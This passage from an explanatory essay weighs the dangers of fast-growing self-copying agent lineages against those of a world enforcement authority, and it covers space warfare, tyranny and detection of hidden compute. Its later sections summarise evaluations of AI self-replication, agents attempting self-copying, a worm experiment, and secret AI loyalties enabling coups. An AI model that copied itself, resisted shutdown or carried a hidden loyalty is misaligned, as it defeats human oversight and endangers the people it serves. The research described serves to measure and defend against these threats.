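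This could leave them with a good deal. Suppose they burn everything within the first 90 per cent of their final distance and spare the rest. If galaxies are evenly spaced, they keep 27 per cent of their territory (1 − 0.9³), because so much of a sphere's volume lies near its surface. They would then lose nearly three quarters of what they had hoped to use if they copied a locust.

Hanson agreed that whoever controls a large part of the early frontier can control a large part of whatever remains unburned. But they must first compete as aggressively as everyone else, and start enjoying their resources only once they are too far behind the frontier to affect it. He thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control.

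One reply is that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a patient human. But the probe's self-control helps only after launch. Somebody must first pay for an expansion whose main benefits may be billions of years away, and Assadi doubts that people will give up consumption now for that.

The probes must also preserve the instruction that tells them when to stop. A lineage that lost it through a copying error would become a locust, and over many generations there would be many chances for this to happen. Error-correcting codes make such accidents extremely rare. In a simple version, a probe keeps three copies of its instructions and follows the majority wherever they differ. If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of an error at a given place, and the errors are independent, the majority is wrong there about three times in a trillion. With five copies,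 it is wrong about once in 100,000 trillion.

The codes guard against accidents, but not against a mistake in the original instructions or a deliberate rewrite. They also make lock-in easy, since they would preserve a foolish instruction for as long as a wise one. Shulman mentions an alternative in which the probes carry only an instruction to obey orders sent later, which would travel behind the frontier. The senders could then change their minds, but anyone who learned to forge an order could take over the fleet.

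### When neighbours cannot take what you have

Under defence dominance, holding resources takes much less effort than seizing them, so a community could stop racing much sooner. Assadi notes that a strong enough defensive advantage removes the need for collective action. The Andamanese did not have to match the growth of farming societies or sign a treaty with them until ships could reach their islands. Because such protection can end, Assadi requires a defensive advantage to be stable as well as strong.

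A rough calculation shows how large the defender's advantage would have to be. Suppose a eudaemonic community owns 1 per cent of the world's resources, spends a tenth of that on defence and faces a single power that owns the other 99 per cent. If an attacker has to spend more than 10 times as much as the defender, conquest uses up more resources than the community owns. If the attacker has to spend more than 990 times as much, the larger power doesn't have enough resources to win. Only the second figure rises as the rival grows richer.

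Space may provide such an advantage. The commenter on Carlsmith's talk who put the chance of defence dominance at about 80 per cent reasoned that distant resources take a lot of time and effort to reach, so whoever arrives first can protect them easily. Millidge, who is not a physicist, makes a more detailed case in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025). It concerns a war between two civilisations, one controlling the Milky Way and the other Andromeda, about 2.5 million light-years away. Each can use the energy of its entire galaxy.

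Rob Wiblin, of the careers advice group 80,000 Hours, explains why each of the attacker's main weapons would be hard to use effectively. A galaxy's lasers firing together could deliver 10³⁵ watts, enough to blow the Earth apart in about a thousandth of a second, and the beam would arrive without warning. But the attacker would see the target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to get there. It could hit a star or a planet, whose path is predictable, but not a habitat that keeps changing course at random.

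Projectiles could steer towards a moving target, but at 90 per cent of the speed of light they would give a defender who saw the launch more than 250,000 years' warning. Pushing one off course also takes far less energy than launching it. Invasion ships would also have to stop. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes Millidge's explanation that they must carry their own braking fuel, which the attacker has to accelerate as well. If braking took nine tonnes of fuel for each tonne of ship, the attacker would have to launch ten tonnes to deliver one. While braking, the ships would point their exhaust at the defenders for thousands of years.

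Millidge concludes that an attacker would probably use more resources than it could gain. This holds only for a mature, well-prepared defender. A first strike might need few resources to defeat a young civilisation, or one that had built everything around its stars. A mature civilisation can scatter its habitats for safety, but they would use energy less efficiently than structures built around stars.

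Wiblin adds that even a paperclip maximiser would make more paperclips by staying at home than by invading its neighbours. This may not be true of a locust, which was going to burn the matter anyway. To be safe from a locust, the eudaemonic community may have to make conquest impossible, not just unprofitable. In the example, that requires an advantage of 990 to 1 instead of 10 to 1.

Writers disagree about whether defence would win a war in space. Carlsmith is surprised at how confidently people tell him that it will. *Colder Wars* concludes instead that deterrence will fail in space and that pre-emptive strikes are almost certain. *In Defense of Space Offense* (Kleitz 2025) argues that space conflict favours whichever side takes the initiative. Kleitz is writing about states, which fight over distances that a signal crosses in moments, so the article is more relevant to the coming decades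 than to a war between galaxies. But an early war could decide who settles the galaxies.

Even if defence is stronger than attack, losses could be large, because locusts can also claim territory that nobody holds yet. The same commenter's estimate of a 20 per cent loss from ignoring locusts follows if they take everything when attack is stronger and nothing when defence is stronger. If they won half of the unclaimed territory in a fair race, as in Shulman's example, when defence is stronger, the expected loss would be 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60 per cent. If they held only 1 per cent of the early frontier and won a matching share, the expected loss would be about 21 per cent. Keeping locusts rare at the start may therefore be worth more than any later defence.

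### Where good agents cannot copy

Carlsmith admits that he chose the locust's values to defeat the strategy-stealing assumption. Real competition may never produce such an agent. It may not have a single winner either, because the winner may depend on the environment, as a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. But he also lists more ordinary ways good values could be a handicap.

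Better preparation could reduce some of the advantages that rivals have over agents with human values. Agents with human values may have to protect fragile humans, a weakness their rivals don't share. Shelters and settlements in many places would help, and a rich civilisation could afford them. A rival may also save effort by not caring whether its successors share its values. Where values are stored as data, that saving is trivial, because error correction can preserve them with little effort. Error correction helps less in a society whose members keep learning and arguing.

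Haste is harder for good agents to match. An agent that never asks whether its plan causes suffering may beat one that stops to think, even if the hasty agent would have rejected the plan had it thought about it. Good agents can postpone much of their thinking by claiming resources first and deciding later how to use them. But they have to judge irreversible steps before taking them, so they would need to do that thinking before the race began. A rule that made everyone wait would help more, but someone would have to enforce it against hasty agents.

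Some values may also be easier to spread than others, whatever their merits. The response should mostly be preparation, such as trustworthy AI advisers that could help people recognise manipulation. Ordinary laws against fraud could cover the worst cases. An authority that decided which values people may promote would do more harm than good, since it could easily lock in its own.

Moral constraints may put a good agent at a disadvantage to a paperclip maximiser that is willing to lie, cheat and steal. More preparation won't remove this disadvantage, because the good agent already knows these tactics would work and refuses to use them. Courts can remove much of it by making lies and theft unprofitable for everyone. They would have to police what agents do to one another, but not what agents value or how fast they grow.

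The most competitive strategy might also involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny. Carlsmith points out that the success of free societies, which some people find reassuring, is evidence from only about a hundred years and a few of the possible political systems. If miserable digital workers produced more than contented ones, a good agent could look for a humane method that worked equally well. If none existed, it would have to either accept slower growth or get the practice banned everywhere. The case for enforcement is clearest here, but defence dominance would also make enforcement hardest here, because the workers would live inside territory that outsiders could not enter.

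### What would still need policing

Even if the optimists are right about both copying and defence, each community would have to police itself. Wiblin explains that an attacker's best hope is to sneak self-replicating probes into the defender's galaxy and strike from close range. The defender would have to find and destroy almost every probe, even during a bombardment. A locust that arose inside the galaxy would pose the same problem without having to travel there. So if defence dominates, many local authorities over copying would replace a single world authority, and each would need thorough surveillance.

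People would also be in danger before any of these defences existed. Wiblin notes that humanity lives on one planet, whose orbit anyone can predict for billions of years. On Earth, a lineage of agents can reach its neighbours' computers in a fraction of a second, so distance gives no protection. Until people had something like the Andaman Islands to retreat to, they would still need laws against theft and coups, and a way to stop a lineage that took over other people's machines.

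Even communities that could hold their own borders would need rules for dividing unclaimed territory, and for any weapon or accident that could destroy everyone at once. Strong borders also wouldn't help the people inside a cruel community. Wiblin expects whoever settles a galaxy first to keep it, so a tyranny that arrived first might last as long as the galaxy did. Unlike a bad singleton, it would ruin only part of the universe, but its neighbours would have no way to overthrow it.

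## The case that strong enforcement is the greater danger

Some economists and legal scholars think an authority strong enough to stop every fast-growing lineage would be more dangerous than most of the problems it could solve. Such an authority might leave nowhere free, unlike a tyranny that held only one galaxy.

### A tyranny without neighbours

In extracts from a book chapter that he posted on Econlib (2005), the economist Bryan Caplan asks why the worst regimes of the twentieth century ended so soon. He notes that Hitler's thousand-year Reich lasted less than 13 years and ended in military defeat. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China let people return to fairly normal lives after Mao. Totalitarian rule is not much of a long-term danger if it always fails quickly, but if these regimes were merely unlucky, later tyrants could learn from their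 mistakes.

Caplan thinks a regime's survival depends mainly on succession, because each generation of leaders must hand over to people who still believe in the regime. Shielding future leaders from foreign ideas would make it fall behind freer countries, but letting them learn from abroad would cause some of them to lose faith. A world tyranny would escape this dilemma because it would have no rivals to fall behind, so it could safely shut out unwelcome ideas even if it stagnated as a result.

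Small changes in loyalty matter a great deal over long periods. Suppose each leader rules for 25 years and each handover has an 80 per cent chance of preserving the system. The regime would have about a one in 7,500 chance of surviving the 40 handovers in a thousand years. If isolation raised each handover's chance to 99 per cent, the regime would have a 67 per cent chance of lasting that long.

The law professor Ilya Somin adds that a free country can endanger a tyranny just by existing. In The Volokh Conspiracy, he points to the Soviet bloc, where the example of freer societies encouraged unrest and then reforms that brought the system down. A global regime, like Bostrom's bad singleton, would have no neighbours to overthrow it or set an example. In a Cato Institute essay, he argues that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet". He also argues that voters, who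 already know little about what their national governments do, would know even less about a global one.

In a later post on Econlib (2008), Caplan gives a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. He calls this a guess and says he has never lost sleep over it. But he warns that exaggerated fears of catastrophe could become the excuse for a world government that turns out worse than the catastrophe. He thinks history shows that people underrate inaction, since many countries grew rich without doing anything in particular about poverty, while many that waged "total war" on it choked off growth and starved.

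One reader of Caplan's 2005 post argued that officials already ignore constitutional limits, and would do so more readily if nobody could leave. Another replied that a world federation would leave a would-be despot without a foreign enemy to justify extraordinary powers. That reply would not apply to an authority created to suppress replicators. Such an authority would always have an enemy, because a hidden lineage might exist on any computer and nobody could ever prove that the last one was gone.

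Stagnation would be safe only if there were no rivals anywhere, including in space. Someone at Carlsmith's talk asked what would happen if a civilisation that had limited its own competitiveness met aliens that had not. Carlsmith accepted that the civilisation would probably lose, but guessed that life is too rare for any aliens to be close enough to matter.

### Decay without competition

Hanson fears that a world government would slowly decay. In *Will World Government Rot?*, on Overcoming Bias, he divides complex systems into those that keep improving and those that decay. The biosphere has kept accumulating innovations, and industries with many competing firms also innovate. But individual organisms age and die, older firms grow more slowly, industries with only a few firms innovate much less, and empires rise and fall.

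He uses software to explain the mechanism. As programmers add features and adapt a program to new machines, each change makes the program's parts depend more on one another. Further changes take more work, so programmers make fewer of them. A thorough reorganisation helps for a while, but eventually someone has to replace the whole program. Legal codes become tangled similarly. The emperor Justinian had Roman law simplified, and Napoleon later adapted Justinian's code.

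In all these cases, something newer can replace whatever has decayed. A world government that suppressed every rival would prevent this. Hanson does not claim to have proved that global governance would decay. He asks which features distinguish systems that decay from those that don't, and whether keeping a global system very simple and modular would be enough to protect it.

A decaying enforcer might fail just when people needed it. One speaker in the dialogue *A Brief Chat on World Government* suggests that organisations without rivals decline until they are barely competent enough to survive, then collapse when two crises come at once. If two unrelated kinds of crisis each have a 5 per cent chance of occurring in any year, both will occur in the same year about once every 400 years. An authority that failed that often would offer little protection against a locust, which needs only one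 long gap in enforcement.

Hanson later decided that he had missed the most worrying possibility, a competent world government. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, on Overcoming Bias, he considers a world that adopts futarchy, his proposed form of government. Citizens would choose measurable goals, and betting markets would identify the policies most likely to achieve them. Such a government might run the whole world well. But if its goal were to last as long as possible while pleasing its residents, it might prevent any rival from arising while humanity drifted comfortably towards extinction.

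He also sees some benefit in stronger government. Overcoming Bias' *Dangers of Competent Governance* predicts that places with harmful goals would deteriorate faster and places with healthy goals would recover faster, which would help in the long run because the healthy places would prevail. This benefit requires several places, because a single world authority would have only one set of goals, and if they were bad, no healthier society could replace it.

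### Police who never retire

Caplan warned that the most dangerous technology would be one that solved the problem of succession, and AI could do so. Assadi explains that values change over time partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. Founders can leave written instructions, but writing never captures everything they meant, and later officials can reinterpret it. An AI doesn't have to age, and its owners could store its goals with error correction, run as many copies as they needed, and reset any copy whose goals had changed. A human dictator could achieve some of this if medicine ever allowed people to live indefinitely.

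Assadi would count a civilisation preserved in this way as having chosen its future if some group of humans had decided what goals to give the AIs. But the group could be very small, and everyone born later would live with its decision.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman made the most detailed case that such rule could last, in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). They argue that digital storage could preserve even very complicated values without losing any information. If AI developers learn to control their systems' goals, an institution run by those systems could pursue almost any values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. The institution would need the support of most of the world's economic and military powers at the start, and enough strength to defend itself afterwards.

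People who take lock-in seriously have admitted how uncertain it is. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky called it one of the weakest parts of his case for the importance of this century, and described his discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* later supplied much of the technical detail he lacked, but nobody has tested any institution for even a small fraction of the periods it discusses.

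A government run by AI would be a very large software system, and Hanson's examples suggest one way it might fail. If the government kept resetting its police, they could not learn to catch lineages that hide in new ways, but if it let them learn, their values might change. The government could restart an old copy and ask it to approve each proposed update, but the old copy might not understand the update well enough to judge it. This problem resembles Caplan's dilemma about succession, except that the pressure to learn comes from the lineages the police are trying to catch.

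AI would also remove a tyrant's need for human soldiers and officials, who may refuse an order or change sides. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways a small group could seize power without them. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AIs loyal only to them. Someone inside an AI company could give its systems a secret loyalty that would persist after governments and armies adopted them. Or a few people could get exclusive access to AIs far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or cyberattack.

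An enforcement agency run by AI would be an obvious target for these methods, because whoever controlled it would already have surveillance and weapons. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* warns that totalitarians could capture institutions that others had built to stop the misuse of dangerous technology. Permanent totalitarianism is not particularly likely, according to the article, because a regime would have to solve hard technical problems and overcome resistance from its own citizens and the rest of the world. That resistance would be weaker if the regime controlled an enforcement agency that the world had already built.

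Rebels might be unable to exhaust or frighten such a police force, even by inflicting heavy losses. Shulman imagines a power that launches a surprise attack and loses 90 per cent of its inhabitants to retaliation. This would be a disaster for people who care about their own survival, but a society of copies that accept deletion every day could regard the losses as routine and run new copies as soon as it had the hardware.

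### Punishment can uphold any rule

The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson showed in 1992 that bad rules need not be harder to maintain than good ones. The review *Punishment* summarises the theory as saying that punishment can stabilise any behaviour within a group.

Boyd and Richerson had to explain why anyone punishes at all. Punishing a cheat is a burden on the punisher but benefits everyone in the group, so members who cooperate but leave the punishing to others do better than those who punish (Henrich and Boyd 2001). Boyd and Richerson's solution was a "moralistic" strategy, which punishes both people who break a rule and people who fail to punish. Once most of the group follows this strategy, members who avoid punishing others are punished themselves.

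Suppose that each member of a group of n agents loses c by obeying a rule, and that each punisher can take p from an offender. If everyone else is moralistic, a single agent should obey whenever

p × (n − 1) > c

Punishing is worthwhile under a similar condition, with the punisher's loss from punishing in place of c. The formula does not include the rule's benefit, so a useless or harmful rule can be as stable as a good one.

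In an invented example, 100 agents live under a rule that each must destroy 5 units of its own output every year. Each punisher takes 1 unit from an offender and spends half a unit doing so. An agent that disobeys alone saves 5 units but loses 99 to punishment by the others. Everyone would be better off without the rule, but nobody gains by being the first to break it. If m agents already refuse both to obey and to punish, each remaining agent loses 5 + 0.5m units by staying loyal and 99 − m by joining them. Joining is better only after 63 agents have rebelled.

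An AI police force would make rebellion harder still. The 100 agents would no longer need to police one another, so their refusal to punish would make no difference. As long as the police had their own resources and the penalty was more than 5 units, each agent would do best to obey, even if all the others had rebelled.

The result shows that a bad rule can last once it is established, but not that people are likely to establish one. Groups with good rules may also prosper and replace groups with bad ones. *Evolving Righteousness in a Corrupt World* describes how cooperation supported by punishment can give a whole group an advantage, which shifts competition from individuals to groups. But a world authority would leave only one group, so competition between groups could no longer remove bad rules.

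Punishment does not reliably protect cooperation. In some experiments, people who contribute nothing to a common fund punish those who do. When theorists added such punishment to a standard model, punishment no longer increased cooperation. We therefore cannot judge whether an enforcer's rules are worth enforcing by how effectively it can punish.

### Stopping new minds before they grow

A lineage that doubles every month is easiest to stop while it is small, when there is little evidence of what it will become. An authority that waits for proof may act too late, so it has a reason to suppress new kinds of mind on suspicion. Carlsmith had this worry when he compared such limits to Cronus eating his children.

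Even a very accurate test would wrongly flag many harmless minds as locusts. Suppose that there are a billion lineages, that one in a million is a locust, and that the test is wrong one time in a thousand. It would flag nearly all of the 1,000 locusts, but also about a million other lineages, so only about one in a thousand of those flagged would be a locust. The authority could retest the suspects by other methods, but it might have only weeks to do so.

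A member of Carlsmith's audience expected "half-locusts" to appear before any pure ones. Carlsmith agreed that there is a gradient and suggested that the same arguments for restraint would apply along it. This would greatly enlarge the authority's task, because many ambitious people and companies value power or growth partly for its own sake. He also notes that selection happens at many levels at once and asks whether an authority would have to stop all of it. Ideas, firms and political movements all compete, and a society that stopped them from competing would stop learning.

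Carlsmith came to regret the word "locust" during the talk, because it makes the agents sound like pests. He ended by reading Louise Glück's poem "Witchgrass", in which a weed tells a gardener that people use its name as a slur. An official who had already dismissed certain minds as pests would be unlikely to discover what was good about them.

He also thinks critics may be too gloomy about a world left to competition. Competition might keep producing new strategies, as it does in nature, rather than fill the universe with copies of one efficient design, as people often imagine. The result could be varied and full of discovery. Agents would have to keep learning to survive, and they might need to cooperate, though he doubts they would be kind to the weak. He compares this world most closely to nature as it is now, which some people love and others find horrifying.

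Another audience member argued that markets reward companies for giving people what they want. Carlsmith replied that markets respond to wants in proportion to the money behind them. If unconscious agents held all the money, the economy could satisfy their preferences perfectly and still contain nothing he valued.

Carlsmith still favours restraint, but his uncertainty weakens the case for enforcement. If a competitive world would keep a third of what makes the future worthwhile, preventing that world is worth a third less than if it would keep nothing.

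### Narrow remits

People who want enforcement without tyranny usually begin by limiting what the authority may do. One questioner suggested to Carlsmith that a society could allow all values except the locust's. Carlsmith agreed that the problem becomes easier if only a narrow range of values needs to be stopped, but he would first check every other way good values might lose. A commenter on Hanson's essay about decay proposed a central body that would handle threats to the whole planet, guarantee human rights, and leave almost everything else to smaller units. This resembles Bostrom's suggestion that a singleton could interfere very little.

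A simple rule is easier to check and leaves less for officials to interpret, so it should also decay more slowly. But even a rule with a narrow purpose may require broad powers to enforce. To find one forbidden lineage, the authority might have to inspect every large computer in the world, and it could use the same access to find its critics.

If politicians can easily widen the authority's remit, they may keep adding offences until it covers everything. If nobody can change the remit, the authority will go on enforcing an old definition of a locust after new kinds of dangerous agent appear, or after people learn that some of the forbidden ones are harmless. A rule about behaviour, such as taking over other people's computers, should age better than a rule about values, because officials would not have to judge what an agent really wants.

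### Divided control

Another safeguard is to require several parties to approve any use of force. Suppose five people or institutions each hold a key. In any crisis, each has a 10 per cent chance of approving an abuse and a 10 per cent chance of blocking a necessary action, and each decides independently.

| Keys needed to act | Chance that an abuse goes ahead | Chance that a necessary action fails |
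|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41 per cent | 0.001 per cent |
| 2 of 5 | 8 per cent | 0.05 per cent |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9 per cent | 0.9 per cent |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05 per cent | 8 per cent |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001 per cent | 41 per cent |

With a single key-holder, both risks would be 10 per cent. Requiring three keys out of five cuts both to less than 1 per cent. This is the strongest evidence that enforcement can avoid both tyranny and helplessness, but it depends on the key-holders failing independently. If all five relied on copies of the same AI, a hidden loyalty in that AI could compromise them all at once, and both risks would return to about 10 per cent. The keys should therefore go to parties that have different interests, use AI systems from different developers and keep humans involved.

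The key-holders must also police one another. *Evolving Righteousness in a Corrupt World* models a population in which some punishers break the rules themselves. The more harshly and equally the population punishes ordinary cheats and corrupt punishers, the more likely cooperation is to survive. Small rewards for honest punishers also help. Once honest punishers are common, they can resist corruption even if corrupt punishers receive somewhat lighter penalties.

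Boyd and Richerson's result also applies to the key-holders. If they punish anyone who fails to support the current rules, they can keep one another loyal to a bad rule as easily as to a good one. Dividing control makes it harder for one faction to capture the authority, but it doesn't help much if all the key-holders have made the same mistake.

### Amendment rules and expiry dates

An authority needs some way to correct such mistakes. Its constitution could require a large majority for any amendment, or two votes several years apart, so that a temporary majority could not rewrite it. But a lineage that doubles monthly can grow about 17-million-fold in two years, so the authority would need emergency powers to deal with it before an amendment could pass. Those powers would give a would-be dictator a strong reason to invent an emergency.

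Constitutions could make it harder to extend the authority's powers than to reduce them. This would reduce the danger of tyranny, but it would also make a necessary ban easier to lift. If a ban on locusts were lifted for even a few years, the effects could be impossible to undo. One compromise would be to make it easy to reduce the authority's power over speech, movement and politics, but hard to reduce its narrow power over fast copying.

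Any amendment rule also needs an electorate that the authority does not control. Officials reset to the same saved state would probably all vote the same way. If the authority decided which new minds could exist, it could also shape future voters.

Expiry dates would make freedom the default, since the authority would lose its powers unless people voted to renew them. But if the public voted every ten years, with a 95 per cent chance of renewal each time, the powers would have only a 36 per cent chance of lasting 200 years. Without them, a lineage that doubles monthly might get out of control within a year. Lawmakers could stagger the dates so that only a few powers came up for renewal at a time, and start each vote years before the deadline.

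A captured authority could also ignore its expiry date. Engineers could prevent this by building its computers to stop working unless several independent key-holders supplied a new code each year. This would be a form of divided control, with the same weakness that one faction could capture most of the keys. It would also give locusts a reason to attack the key-holders, since the police would shut down without the codes.

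### Which mistake could people undo?

None of these safeguards removes both dangers, so it matters which kind of mistake would be easier to correct. Governments that begin with too little enforcement can often add more, and a lineage with a thousandth of the world's resources is still weak enough to stop. But once the lineage holds half, correction may be impossible, and it can grow that much in less than a year if its share doubles every month.

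Some mistakes of leniency could not be corrected. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk mentions vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread and destroy everything in its path. If an agent with very few resources could trigger it, the authorities would have to stop every such agent on its first attempt.

Governments could reverse excessive enforcement if the enforcing authority could still lose power. An unnecessary century-long ban would take away a century of progress, a tiny part of a future that might last billions of years, but it would be much worse for the people who lived and died under it. The authority could reduce the harm to digital minds by saving suspects instead of deleting them, so that a later government could restore any who had been wrongly condemned. The saved files would have to be extremely secure, since some would contain real locusts.

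The worst outcome of enforcement is therefore an authority that is both mistaken and impossible to remove. A rough formula shows how much of that risk would be worth taking. Suppose that such an authority would destroy all the value of the future. Creating it makes sense only if

r < L × (1 − v) × w

Here r is the extra chance of permanent tyranny from creating the authority, and w is the chance that enforcement would work. L is the share of the future's value that people would expect to lose to locusts without the authority, if a locust's share were worth nothing, and v is the fraction of that value that a locust world would keep.

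The optimistic commenter quoted earlier put L at about 20 per cent. If a locust world kept 30 per cent of the value and enforcement worked half the time, up to 7 per cent extra risk of tyranny would be acceptable. If locusts could also win half of all unclaimed territory in a fair race, L would be 60 per cent and the limit would rise to 21 per cent.

Caplan's estimate of 5 per cent is below both limits, but it does not settle the matter. It covers every route to a world tyranny, including futures in which nobody builds an authority of this kind, and he expects moves towards world government to increase the danger. It also includes tyrannies that collapse after a thousand years, which would leave most of a very long future intact.

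The chance that enforcement works and the chance of permanent tyranny are also likely to rise together. If Hanson is right about decay, a world authority might fail to stop locusts, but a tyrannical one would probably also fail eventually. AI police that never drifted would make enforcement more reliable, but they would also help a tyranny last.

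## Can violators be caught before they are too strong?

World authorities, treaties and courts can stop a fast-growing lineage only if somebody notices it while it is still weak. The response window is the time between when a violation becomes detectable and when the violator becomes too strong to stop. Enforcement can work if this window is longer than the time people need to find the violator, agree on a response and carry it out.

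### Ten doublings

If a lineage grows at a steady rate, then

response window = doubling time × log₂(size too large to stop ÷ size first detectable)

The logarithm is the number of times the lineage must double to grow from the smaller size to the larger. Suppose inspectors can first detect a lineage when it runs on 1,000 AI chips, and nobody can stop it once it runs on a million. A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, so there are about ten weeks to stop a lineage that doubles every week and about ten years to stop one that doubles every year.

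Inspectors who visit every 13 weeks could find nothing on one visit and an unstoppable lineage on the next. If the lineage starts growing at a random point in their schedule, they have a 77 per cent chance of visiting during its ten weeks of growth. If governments then need four weeks to confirm the finding and shut the lineage down, the visit has to fall within the first six weeks, and the chance drops to 46 per cent. If the lineage instead doubled yearly, the same inspectors would make about 40 visits before it became unstoppable.

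| Smallest detectable size | Doubling weekly | Doubling monthly | Doubling yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips | 7 weeks | 7 months | 7 years |
| 1,000 chips | 10 weeks | 10 months | 10 years |
| 16 chips | 16 weeks | 16 months | 16 years |

The MIRI draft treaty would require monitoring above a limit of 16 chips. Inspectors who could detect 16 chips instead of 10,000 would have a window about two and a half times as long. Slowing the lineage from weekly to monthly doublings would lengthen the window more than fourfold without better sensors.

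The upper limit of a million chips is only an assumption. A lineage of that size might be easy to stop if it rents all its machines from companies that are willing to switch them off, while a lineage with only 1,000 chips might be impossible to stop if a government backs it.

Better algorithms could also lower the upper limit. If the number of chips a violator needed to do the same harm fell by two-thirds each year, the window would shrink by about 1.6 doublings a year, and all ten would be gone in a little over six years. The authorities would benefit from the same algorithms, so this calculation applies better to a lineage that could cause a catastrophe on its own, for example with a new weapon, than to one that has to overpower everybody else.

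### Minutes to copy, years to build

A 1,000-gigabyte model can cross a 25-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over five minutes, but the copy does nothing until it has a machine to run on. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. If a lineage with a million chips kept doubling every week, it would need all 20.2 million in a little over four weeks. After that, it could grow only as fast as factories made more chips.

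Few companies could supply the chips a lineage would need. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. The lineage would also need electricity. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) estimates that an H100 draws about 1.6 kilowatts including cooling, so a million of them would use as much power as 1.4 million American homes.

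During the fast phase, a lineage would still be spreading across existing machines and not buying chips, so monitoring chip factories would not reveal it. Inspectors would have to monitor cloud companies, corporate networks and the places where developers store their models. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest keeping a model's files inside a few heavily secured data centres. They warn that this may be the only way to monitor every copy, since anyone who has the files can start another one elsewhere. Protecting the files from the most capable governments could take many years.

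The fast phase may not need large data centres either. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes an experiment with a worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine, in an isolated virtual network. A model running on a single graphics processor could keep the worm spreading. Individual copies often failed to break into a machine, but others kept trying. A model that small is much less capable than the best ones, so such a worm might spread widely without becoming very powerful.

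### How well today's systems copy themselves

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has a set of 20 evaluations called RepliBench. They measure skills an AI would need to copy itself across the internet, such as passing a financial service's identity checks or buying computing power. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. The leading models were best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at installing themselves on new machines and keeping their access.

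The tasks are simplified, and AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could copy itself in the real world. To do that, it would have to succeed at every stage in a row. If it had a 60 per cent chance of passing each of four stages, it would pass all four about 13 per cent of the time.

Persistence would help a violating lineage, since 20 independent attempts would give it a 94 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. But defenders may notice its failures. If they have a 50 per cent chance of noticing each failed attempt, and stop the lineage as soon as they notice one, its chance of succeeding before it is stopped is about 23 per cent.

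In 2023 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposed testing the separate skills involved, without requiring a model to be able to escape its developer's control. Later tests come closer to the complete act. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) required a system to move all its own files to another machine and run there. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) uses a similarly strict definition, and one of its tests puts agents in a simulated environment where an automatic process keeps shutting services down.

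AISI reported in 2025 that it had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) says that frontier agents have since attempted it in controlled evaluations. It also says that even people with few resources may soon be able to release a self-copying agent on purpose. A deliberate release that started large could leave less time to respond. If a government launched a lineage on 100,000 chips, the lineage would need only 3.3 doublings to reach a million.

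Defenders still seemed to have the advantage in early 2026. METR assessed the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. According to a summary of its *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them very robust against active efforts to shut them down. The response window depends most on how fast a lineage would double in the real world while people were trying to remove it, and none of these studies establishes that rate.

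### Chips, buildings and electricity

Chips are the easiest part of the system to count. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. That would be enough for a hidden lineage to reach the upper limit in the example without buying anything new.

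Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. Fewer than 20 factories make the relevant chips. Over 80 per cent of data centres' electricity goes to work other than AI, so inspecting every data centre would expose many sensitive sites unrelated to the agreement. A register of chips reveals much less about their owners, but it shows only where a chip is, not which agent is running on it.

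Published studies contain little information about the cost of tracking. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) selected checks that governments could introduce within about a year under existing law, but assessed their costs only qualitatively. If tracking added 1 per cent to the price of a $30,000 chip, tracking 20.2 million chips would cost about $6 billion. Scher and Thiergart estimate that it would take one to three years to add secure monitoring devices to existing chips, and two to five years to replace those chips with more secure ones.

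Searching for large data centres by satellite requires no one's permission, but satellites show only the outside of a building. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a classifier by the researcher Joshua Clymer that recognised every facility in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed every one below. Ten megawatts is enough for about 10,000 H100s, and a site of that size needs unusual cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. The sample was small, and intelligence agencies may do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten also conclude that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape detection if its owner were trying to hide it.

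Electricity records can reveal much smaller sites. Parshall calculates that 16 H100s with cooling draw about 26 kilowatts, roughly as much as 20 American homes. About 943,000 commercial buildings in the United States use at least that much on average, so consumption alone would flag far too many buildings. But most businesses close at night, while an AI site runs around the clock. In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, only six used power nearly as steadily as an AI site would. If the same proportion held for all 943,000, inspectors would have about 7,000 buildings to examine.

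Utilities have already found electrical loads of this size. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing electricity at around 4,000 sites, each using perhaps 20 to 40 kilowatts. The power company compared what it sent down each line with what its customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80 per cent.

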